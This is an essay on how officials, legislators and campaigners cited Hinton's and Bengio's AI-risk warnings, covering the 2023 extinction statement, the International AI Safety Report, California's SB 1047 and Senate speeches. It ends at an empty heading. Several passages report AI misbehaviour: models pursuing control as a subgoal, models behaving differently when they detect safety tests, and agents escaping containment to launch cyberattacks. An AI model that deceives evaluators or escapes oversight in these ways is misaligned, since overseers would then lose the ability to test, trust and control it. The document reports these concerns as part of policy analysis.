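# How governments and campaigners used Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in AI policy

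## What Hinton and Bengio warned of, and why their names carried weight

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research underlies much of modern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, with human extinction as the worst case. Officials soon quoted them, the UK government chose Bengio to chair an international scientific report, and campaigners and legislators named both men in support of bills in California and elsewhere. Critics answered that fame is not evidence, and some argued that the two men's stature drew attention away from harms that AI already causes. Accounts of the warnings are sometimes less precise than the originals, so it helps to start with exactly what Hinton and Bengio said.

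### Two careers and a change of mind

Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied psychology before taking a doctorate in AI, and became a professor at the University of Toronto in 1987. He studies artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1986 he and two colleagues showed that an algorithm called backpropagation let such networks learn their own internal representations of data. Most neural networks still use it, according to ACM (2019), the computing association that gives the Turing Award. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures. He also worked for Google from 2013 until May 2023, when he left at 75. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", but added that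 the company had acted responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his worries about convincing fakes, lost jobs and machines more intelligent than people, which he had once thought were 30 to 50 years away or more.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with statistical models of sequences, work used in a system for reading handwritten cheques. In a 2000 paper he introduced a way to represent the meaning of words as long lists of numbers, an idea that language software has relied on ever since. On 29 March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023),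 the signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Progress had surprised Bengio, and he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The award gave their names weight, but their history gave them more. In the early 2000s, when most of the field had given up on neural networks, the three were among the few who kept working on them, and they turned out to be right. When Hinton and Bengio later issued warnings, they were also warning about the technology they had spent their careers developing. This is a good reason to listen to them but a weaker reason to believe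 them, since being right about whether neural networks could learn is different from being right about what very capable ones will do. LeCun, who had the same award and the same record, did not join the warnings.

What was the argument? Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay of May 2023, built it up in steps:

- Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
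- A computer that learned as well as a person would soon overtake people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than anyone can.
- Engineers already know, up to a point, how to train systems to pursue goals. Somebody could therefore build an autonomous system that pursues goals and is more intelligent than any human.
- If those goals did not firmly include human well-being, the system could do catastrophic harm.

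Bengio saw two main routes to that harm. A malicious person might build such a system on purpose, or well-meaning designers might give it a harmless goal that led it to adopt a dangerous intermediate one. Hinton made much the same point about intermediate goals at a conference that month. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because control helps with almost any other goal.

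This argument concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Every step in it is about what could happen. Bengio acknowledged that no such system existed yet, that harm might not follow even if one did, and that there were "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about the danger. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". By October he and Hinton headed the author list of a position paper that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", as Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are …* noted.

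Press coverage blurred some of this within about a day by attributing a campaign's wording to Hinton. DW's report on his resignation said he told *The New York Times* that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words come from the pause letter, as both Brown and Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*, make clear. The error is small, and Hinton probably would not have objected to the sentiment.

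### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton is the first signatory listed and Bengio the second, ahead of the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 350 people had signed by the time IT Brew published *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included a US congressman, a former president of Estonia and professors who study pandemics and climate change. LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, where he worked.

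The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took those risks seriously. The second aim depended on who signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists, and the center's staff checked each signature by email or personal contact.

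The one-sentence statement could attract so many signatories only because it left out any probability, date, argument or proposed law. A signatory could favour a moratorium, a licensing scheme, more research money or no legislation at all, and chief executives racing to build the technology could sign alongside people who had just asked them to stop. The statement is decent evidence that many well-informed people took the risk seriously in 2023, but it provides almost no support for any particular bill, because nobody who signed it was asked about one.

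### The Nobel lecture and the banquet speech

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton told a reporter that the committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, but the official reason for the award covers only the research.

He then gave two addresses in Stockholm within three days, which are easy to confuse. The Nobel lecture, titled "Boltzmann Machines", was at Stockholm University on 8 December. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture* (2024) contains no remark on risk, safety or policy. This third-party transcript seems to condense the middle of the talk, so it could omit a brief aside. However, the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024) also describes the lecture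 as purely scientific and places Hinton's comments on danger in a separate question-and-answer session.

Hinton explained to the audience, without equations, how a certain kind of network learns. He started from Hopfield's networks, in which each unit is either on or off and each pattern of units has an "energy", a measure of how badly the pattern fits the connections. When the network runs, it settles into a pattern of low energy. Hinton and his collaborator Terry Sejnowski made the units slightly random, so that the network could leave a poor pattern and find a better one. After running for long enough, the network visits each pattern with a probability that depends only on the pattern's energy (*p* is proportional to *e*^(−*E*) when the temperature is set to one).

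During learning, the algorithm strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together while the network is shown real images, and weakens such connections while the network generates, or "dreams", its own. Gradually the generated images come to resemble the real ones. The method was elegant but far too slow. Hinton described how a simplified version, about 17 years later, helped persuade researchers that deep networks could work. He called these machines "historical enzymes" because they set off this change but are no longer needed.

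The policy warnings came two days later, in a speech of about 250 words at the banquet on 10 December. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits” in Nobel Prize acceptance speech* prints it in full. Hinton began with the benefits, saying that higher productivity would be a wonderful advance for humanity if people could share it equally. He then named three harms that AI already causes: echo chambers that feed people content to make them indignant, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing by criminals. For the near future, he feared new viruses and weapons "that decide by themselves who to kill or maim". He said all of these needed "urgent and forceful attention from governments and international organizations".

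He then turned to the "longer term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. He said there was now evidence that if companies chasing short-term profits created such beings, safety would not be their top priority, but he did not say what the evidence was. He may have been thinking of OpenAI. Two months earlier, in a telephone interview for Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he had named it as a company that should not be able to put safety research "on the back burner". His tone had hardened since May 2023, when he attributed the race between companies to capitalism and said Google had done nothing wrong.

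Hinton's requests in the banquet speech were modest. He asked governments to attend to the short-term risks, and on the existential threat he asked for research into how to stop the new beings "from wanting to take control". He proposed no bill, agency, licence or treaty. A campaigner who quotes the speech in favour of a law against loss of control has to combine his request to governments with the threat he described in the next paragraph. Hinton might well approve, since he said in the October interview that governments could force big companies to spend much more on safety research, but he did not make that connection at the banquet.

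In October, Hinton hoped the prize would make him "more credible" in the scientific dispute over whether language models really understand what they say. By December, he was applying the same idea to his talks on AI risk. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows …* (2024). Strangers were already asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. According to the website of the Canadian radio station CJME, he planned to do little further research and to spend his time urging people to work on safety.

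### Citing, appointing, endorsing

Other people can use this kind of standing in several ways. *Citation* means quoting or mentioning an expert's warning in support of a policy, with or without the expert's involvement, as when a minister reads out a line from Hinton's banquet speech. *Appointment* means that a government gives an expert an official task, such as chairing a report. The government gets months of the expert's work and judgement, within terms that it sets. *Endorsement* means that an expert publicly backs a particular bill or demand, and only endorsement shows what the expert thinks of the measure itself. Whether the expert's name changed anybody's decision, and whether that decision was a good one, are separate questions in every case.

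Suppose the engineer who designed a town's only bridge reports that it has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. Nobody knows the bridge better, and the council would be foolish to ignore her. A councillor cites her report and proposes to ban lorries, but the main problem is salt in the cables. The ban would reduce the chance of collapse only to 9 per cent and send heavy traffic past a school. New cables would reduce it to 2 per cent at a lower cost. The engineer is right about the danger, but the ban is still a poor law. Her expertise covers what lorries do to cables, but not road safety outside the school.

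Hinton has acknowledged this gap. In May 2023 he wished for "a nice, simple solution I could push" and said he had none. In October 2024 he contrasted AI with climate change, where, he said, everybody knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon. Asked in Stockholm two months later what responsible regulation looks like, he replied that scientists must first agree on a fix before politicians can act on it, and that "we haven't finished the first thing yet". He also does not claim to know how large the danger is. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he called it crazy to be sure that all will be well and equally crazy to be sure that machines will take over.

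Both men also proposed policies. Hinton suggested an agreement on AI weapons modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bengio, besides backing the pause, wanted Canada to bring in immediate rules against "counterfeiting humans" with AI-powered bots, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI” in public letter*. Some such proposals rest partly on the two men's expertise. Hinton is speaking about his own subject when he says that publishing a large model's weights (the learned connection strengths that make it work) lets a bad actor retrain it for harm. But whether a legislature should therefore restrict publication also depends on what outside researchers and small companies would lose, and on whether developers abroad would publish anyway. Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics does not make him especially qualified to judge those questions.

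## How governments used them: the 2023 UK summit and the International AI Safety Report

Governments began by citing the warnings without naming Hinton or Bengio. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that the alarm over generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. He referred to scientists and experts only as a group. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, read out the extinction statement at the Royal Society in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", without mentioning that Hinton and Bengio headed the list.

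Sunak argued that leaders had to act even on an unlikely risk if the consequences were serious enough, especially when the technology's own developers were worried. He announced a public institute to test new AI models and proposed an international panel of experts. He did not use the statement, which proposed no law, to call for one. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate" something it did not yet fully understand. He also told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen.

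News of the summit came in early June, about a week after the extinction statement, and Sunak later gave the experts' concern as a reason for acting. Both facts suggest that the warnings influenced the government, but neither separates Hinton's and Bengio's influence from that of the hundreds of other signatories. Sunak's stated reason may also not be the full explanation, since politicians tend to give whichever reasons sound best.

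### The summit at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government, about 150 representatives of governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended. Sunak wanted them to agree on what the risks were because he thought countries could not work together on risks they understood differently.

On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response, so the declaration did not commit them to any particular law. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release.

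Bengio was among the experts who gave evidence and advice at the summit. DW also reported that participants had disagreed beforehand about whether to prioritize immediate risks or the end of the world. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that "Turing Prize Winner and 'godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio" would chair a new international report, and said that Guterres supported the plan. Sunak had relied on a list of unnamed experts a week earlier, but he used Bengio's award and nickname to introduce this report, which other governments would have to trust.

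It is unclear whether Hinton attended the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the governments and organisations that attended but not individuals, and Sunak did not mention him. Coulter (2024) reported for Reuters that Hinton declined an invitation to the next summit, in Seoul, because an injury made it difficult to fly. According to TechSpot, Hinton told the BBC that "people in Downing Street" had consulted him, and that he had recommended a universal basic income, a fixed payment to everybody, because he expected AI to take many mundane jobs.

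### How Bengio and his colleagues make the report

The UK commissioned the report, and the other governments at Bletchley agreed to support it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio to summarising existing research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. He was not to produce new research or recommend policies. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he described the job as establishing "the scientific lay of the land".

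The detailed rules for the first editions are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The process has five steps:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Each country from the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN and the European Union do so too, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, joined them later.
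3. A secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, helps to recruit the writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.
4. The panel meets at least twice to discuss drafts, with the chair presiding. For the January 2025 edition, the secretariat also gathered comments from companies and civil society.
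5. The chair and secretariat look for consensus. If they cannot find it, the chair decides, and panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The chair therefore makes all final decisions, including on wording. The rules also require the report to stay neutral on policy, show where experts disagree and be open about contributors' interests.

Governments can influence the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though none can veto a sentence. The UK government went too far when it said, in presenting the report, that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". The secretariat sits inside a British government body, and the people who comment on the drafts include government nominees, some of whom are officials. Canada, for instance, nominated its chief science adviser, according to the UK government's list of panel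 members. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another panel member, said in 2024 that he was glad the writers had taken up his "major suggestions". None of this is improper, since reviewers are supposed to influence a draft.

Sunak's model was the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Governments have much more power over those reports than over Bengio's. Like Bengio's team, IPCC authors come from many countries, summarise existing studies and leave policy choices to governments. But government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This is slow, and a single country can hold up a sentence, but governments cannot easily disown a text their own delegates approved.

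Bengio can publish, within months, a finding that a government dislikes, but the government can then refuse to back the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a middle course for a separate UN body. An advisory council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, in the hope that this would "encourage political buy-in".

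### What the editions found

Bengio's interim report, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, with contributions from more than 70 experts. It was commissioned to study frontier AI but covered a much wider range of harms, including scams, bias, lost jobs, market concentration, environmental damage, and privacy and copyright violations, as well as loss of control.

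The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* concludes that "Experts have different views on the risk of humanity losing control over AI", and does not take a side. Experts also disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and about whether AI systems had made real progress on problems such as causal reasoning.

About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. They organised it around what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. They found broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control. Opinions differed about later systems. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention.

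Bengio (2025) introduced the first of two shorter updates on 15 October, writing that AI was "evolving too quickly for an annual report to suffice".

The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. Its main findings, as set out in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), were mostly about things that had already happened:

- At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, though estimated adoption was below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
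- Criminals were using AI in cyberattacks, and deepfakes were increasingly common in fraud. Of 20 popular "nudify" apps in one study, 19 specialised in simulated undressing of women.
- Several companies had released models with stronger safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control does not appear by name among these highlights. The closest item is a finding that some models can tell a safety test from real use and behave differently in each. This matters because a test is of little use if the model behaves well only while being tested, though a model that does this is still far from being one that nobody can stop. The writers reported "a high degree of convergence" on their core findings, though experts still disagreed on some questions. Bengio was blunter in an interview with the newsletter Transformer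 (2026), saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

### How governments received it

British ministers, whose government had paid for the secretariat, welcomed the interim edition. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said it would "play a substantial role informing our discussions" at the Seoul summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* includes her comment and praise from 13 academics and officials, some of whom had worked on the report. One of the 13, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, used her comment to ask public leaders to deal with bias and disinformation now, while preparing for more powerful systems.

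However, the Seoul summit drew a smaller audience than Bletchley. It was mostly virtual, and Canada and the Netherlands had said in April that they would not attend. Coulter found that attention had moved from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI needs.

Bengio's team presented the first full edition in Paris in February 2025. The US Department of Commerce was among the bodies named on it, but the new American administration had little patience with AI safety. Axios (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Vance was attacking a general attitude, not this report specifically. The hosts' priorities also seem to have shifted, judging by the summits' titles, which went from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later.

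The 2026 edition appeared about two weeks before the Delhi meeting. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said it would give governments a strong evidence base for "the right decisions". Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is not clear why. They may have objected to the content, or the administration may have been leaving international agreements in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment.

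The refusal did not stop publication, and China, the UK and the European Union all supported the report. But the report was meant to give countries a common starting point, and the United States, where most of the leading developers work, had now withdrawn its support. This is a drawback of letting governments advise on the report without asking them to approve it. An IPCC-style procedure might have kept the United States involved, though it might also have prevented any report from being published.

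None of these officials named a law or budget that the report had changed. Commissioning it was still sensible, because a government that receives an alarming warning with no agreed remedy needs to know how good the evidence is, whether or not the warning turns out to be right.

### A chair who campaigns

Bengio had already campaigned on AI risk when the UK appointed him chair, having signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. He later supported California's SB 1047. On 22 October 2025, a week after releasing the first update, he promoted a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

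Bengio's demands became more specific in 2026. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, and he called the dangers "real and imminent" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for frontier AI to be licensed, for liability insurance to be compulsory, and for developers to be required to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. In an essay for Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) told researchers who truly prioritise safety that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". By 13 October he and Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

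These are policy recommendations, which the report's rules exclude, and they come from the man who has the final say over its text. A critic could reasonably question whether someone who has told staff to leave the AI companies can judge those companies' safety work impartially.

The October essay raises a more awkward problem, because in it Bengio advised researchers to leave their employers while recruiting for his own organisation. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote in the essay that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that what LawZero and others like it lacked was "time, and people like you". LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio plainly believes in what it does, but he has a stake in its success. If the next edition has to compare LawZero's approach with the large companies'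 methods and the panel cannot agree on the paragraph, the rules give the decision to Bengio, provided he is still chair.

Strong opinions alone should not disqualify a chair, because almost anybody who knows enough to do the job will have a view of the danger. LeCun, for example, has publicly dismissed it. The more important question is whether the procedure can keep the chair's opinion out of the text.

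The safeguards help up to a point. The ban on recommendations keeps Bengio's proposals for licences and insurance out of the report, and panel members can record their dissent in a footnote that every reader will see. But the chair chooses the writers, and only panel members have a right to a footnote. A researcher who thinks the whole field exaggerates the danger has no such right unless a government nominates him. Disclosing a conflict of interest also does not remove it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the experts as having "collectively had full discretion" over the content, but the 2024 rules allow the chair to overrule them.

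The editions are the best evidence of whether Bengio slanted the report, and they suggest he did not. He has warned about loss of control since 2023, yet the interim edition presented it as a question on which experts differ. He had the power to confine the report to the risks he campaigns about, but it grew to include bias, copyright and market concentration. The 2026 press release came from his own office and gave more space to deepfakes and cyberattacks than to anything resembling extinction. The report and press release are much more cautious than his speech to the Security Council. The writers could still have slanted the report by omitting material, and outsiders would need to see the drafts and the panel's comments to rule that out.

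Bengio's campaign of autumn 2026 came too late to affect the February edition. It will make the next edition harder to defend if he chairs it, because a government that dislikes a finding can attack the chair instead of the evidence. The UK could easily reduce this problem by appointing a co-chair who does not campaign and giving that person final say over what the report says about company safety practices and any method LawZero is developing.

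## How campaigners and legislators used them: SB 1047 and later bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, better known as SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio both endorsed it, so Wiener could cite their support for the bill as well as their warnings about AI. Bengio had not been able to back specific policies in his report for the UK, whose rules excluded policy recommendations.

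### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. In June 2024 a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told TIME that no existing system qualified. Developers of models above the threshold would have had to:

- test whether a model could cause "critical harm", for example by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction or badly damage critical infrastructure;
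- put safeguards in place to reduce that risk;
- be able to shut down a model while it remained in their control.

The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns, and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

Legislators softened the bill as they revised it. They exempted developers from the shutdown rule once a model had left their control, which mattered to companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that after lobbying by Anthropic, legislators also made clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public.

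In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation that published the extinction statement in 2023. Hinton and Bengio, the first two signatories of that statement, were willing to support the bill a year later.

### The letter of 7 August 2024

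In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio and Hinton urged Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers to back SB 1047. Their co-signatories were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor.

In the letter, the four professors, three of whom had spent their careers in AI, wrote that people could misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that autonomous AI agents would increase the danger. They conceded that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but saw "a real possibility" that some would emerge within years.

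The rest is about the bill, which they called "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They noted that it required no licence or permission to train a model and relied on companies' own assessments of risk, which anyone could check against the text. They also predicted that large companies would not leave California, the world's fifth-largest economy, over safety tests, and said that the bill was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. Lessig's legal training is useful for comparing the rules, but expertise in neural networks is little help in predicting where companies will locate.

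Opponents disputed the comparison with Europe. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, wrote with seven other organisations that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act. Both sides could be right, since the bill could be lighter than the Act overall but stricter in places.

The professors invoked their expertise most directly when they wrote that, as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", they could say confidently that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. Expertise in AI helps in judging how probable the risks are, but whether they justify a legal duty also depends on the burdens the duty would impose and what else the state could do.

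One of the professors' arguments is weak. They wrote that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if those risks really are science fiction, but even a company that never comes near a catastrophe has to pay for tests and lawyers. Their argument about incentives is more persuasive, and its strength doesn't depend on who made it. Companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required, but the professors saw no reason to rely on promises when those companies stood to gain so much from breaking them.

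### How Wiener's office used the two names

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 later that month. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill had the support of "both of the top two most cited AI researchers of all time". The Center for AI Safety had introduced Hinton and Bengio in much the same way in 2023. Citation counts are a good guide to researchers' influence within their field, but they don't show whether $100 million is a sensible threshold.

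In the press release, Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks, and that "legislation with real teeth" was critical. Earlier in the release, Wiener called the same bill "light touch". A law with few duties and firm enforcement could be both, but the two descriptions could easily leave a reader unsure how strict the bill was.

Bengio published an article in *Fortune* supporting the bill on the day of the Assembly vote. In September Hinton signed a statement by about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories supported the bill, which OpenAI opposed. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their statement was better evidence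 for the bill than another famous person's endorsement, because some of them worked at the companies that would have to run the tests.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed votes in the legislature. The state Senate had passed the bill in May, before the professors' letter, and the idea was popular. Brice mentions a September YouGov poll in which nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported it.

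### The case against

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, but LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, opposed it. Their disagreement made it harder to rely on credentials in the debate. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed the bill, arguing in *Fortune* that it was well intended but would harm American innovation.

LeCun worked for Meta, and Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, some of it from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. These commercial ties are a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

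Eight California members of Congress argued in an August letter to Newsom, quoted by NetChoice, that no developer could fully control how people used its models, and that guaranteeing particular outcomes might be impossible without weakening users' privacy. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also urged a veto. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The four professors had already answered this point by saying that Congress was gridlocked, and two years later it still had not passed any guardrails on AI development.

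NetChoice and its allies argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating developers. That approach works well for fraud but badly for a biological attack, because prosecution would come only after people had died. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a model of the kind the bill covered to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case. In support, they cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were correct, it would do little for their argument, because the danger could come from a person who wants a weapon, whether or not the model has intentions of its own.

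Their third objection was narrower and better. The bill based a model's cost on the "average market prices of cloud compute", but large customers negotiate private prices and discounts, so a developer spending close to $100 million might not know whether the law applied. This drafting problem was real but fixable, and the professors' letter did not address it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. He said that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. Newsom (2024) nevertheless wrote that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and that he disagreed with anybody who thought there was no problem to solve.

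Wiener complained that Governor Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, but both criticisms can be true. A rule that covers only models that are expensive to train can miss dangerous cheaper models and burden safe expensive ones. Training cost is still relevant, because models that cost more to train are usually more capable. A rule based on use also has a gap, because the same general-purpose model can write a shopping list or help with a pathogen, and its developer may not know about either use.

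A size threshold was therefore a reasonable starting point. Small models might also be dangerous, but that was a reason to add to the bill later. Newsom had a stronger case for wanting rules that could change with the technology.

Newsom also asked for a solution based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office replied that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and that it was absurd to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis. This is the clearest misuse of authority in the episode, because eminent people can help write a bill without any evidence that its threshold is in the right place. Wiener's office did offer some data, including a survey in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted the field to prioritise safety more, but the survey also measures what experts think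 of the risk.

Newsom then relied on a prominent AI scientist too, as Wiener had relied on Hinton and Bengio. He did not mention either of them in his veto message. On the same day, the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the "godmother of AI", Li, would help develop guardrails for the state. She would work with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The announcement did not mention that Li had campaigned against the bill or that she had an AI company.

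Hinton's and Bengio's endorsement of SB 1047 did not prevent Governor Newsom from vetoing it. It may have helped get the danger taken seriously, since Newsom still felt he had to say that the risk was real. But OpenAI, Pelosi and much of the technology industry wanted a veto, and Newsom could easily find experts to support one.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Newsom's signature is poor evidence that Hinton's and Bengio's support had finally persuaded him, because by then he had a report from the experts he had chosen.

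### Sanders and the data centres

In Washington, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, relied more on Hinton than on Bengio. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that Hinton had warned him of "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI" (Congressional Record, 2026). On 24 March he described Hinton as the godfather of AI and a Nobel laureate, and said Hinton believed there was "a 10- to 20-percent chance they wipe us out". He was arguing for a ban on building new AI data centres, which he planned to introduce the next day (Congressional Record, 2026).

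The two speeches describe different outcomes. People could lose control of AI and survive, so the chance of losing control must be at least as high as the chance of extinction. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, also reports Hinton's figure as the chance that AI wipes out humans, so Sanders did not invent the more alarming version. Still, the figure is one man's estimate, and Sanders did not tell the Senate what period it covered or how Hinton had reached it.

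Extinction was also only one of Sanders's reasons for the ban. He spent most of the March speech on jobs, children's mental health, privacy, deepfakes and electricity bills. A ban on new data centres makes some sense as a response to electricity bills, but it addresses the risk of extinction much less directly, because companies could keep training more dangerous models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. Sanders also called for international cooperation, which his bill could not provide.

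Sanders used Bengio in a similar way, naming him among the experts who signed the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Sanders could fairly cite them in favour of slowing down, but they had not asked for a ban on data centres. He also listed Elon Musk as one of these experts, though he had earlier named Musk among the billionaires pushing AI for wealth and power.

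### The kill switch

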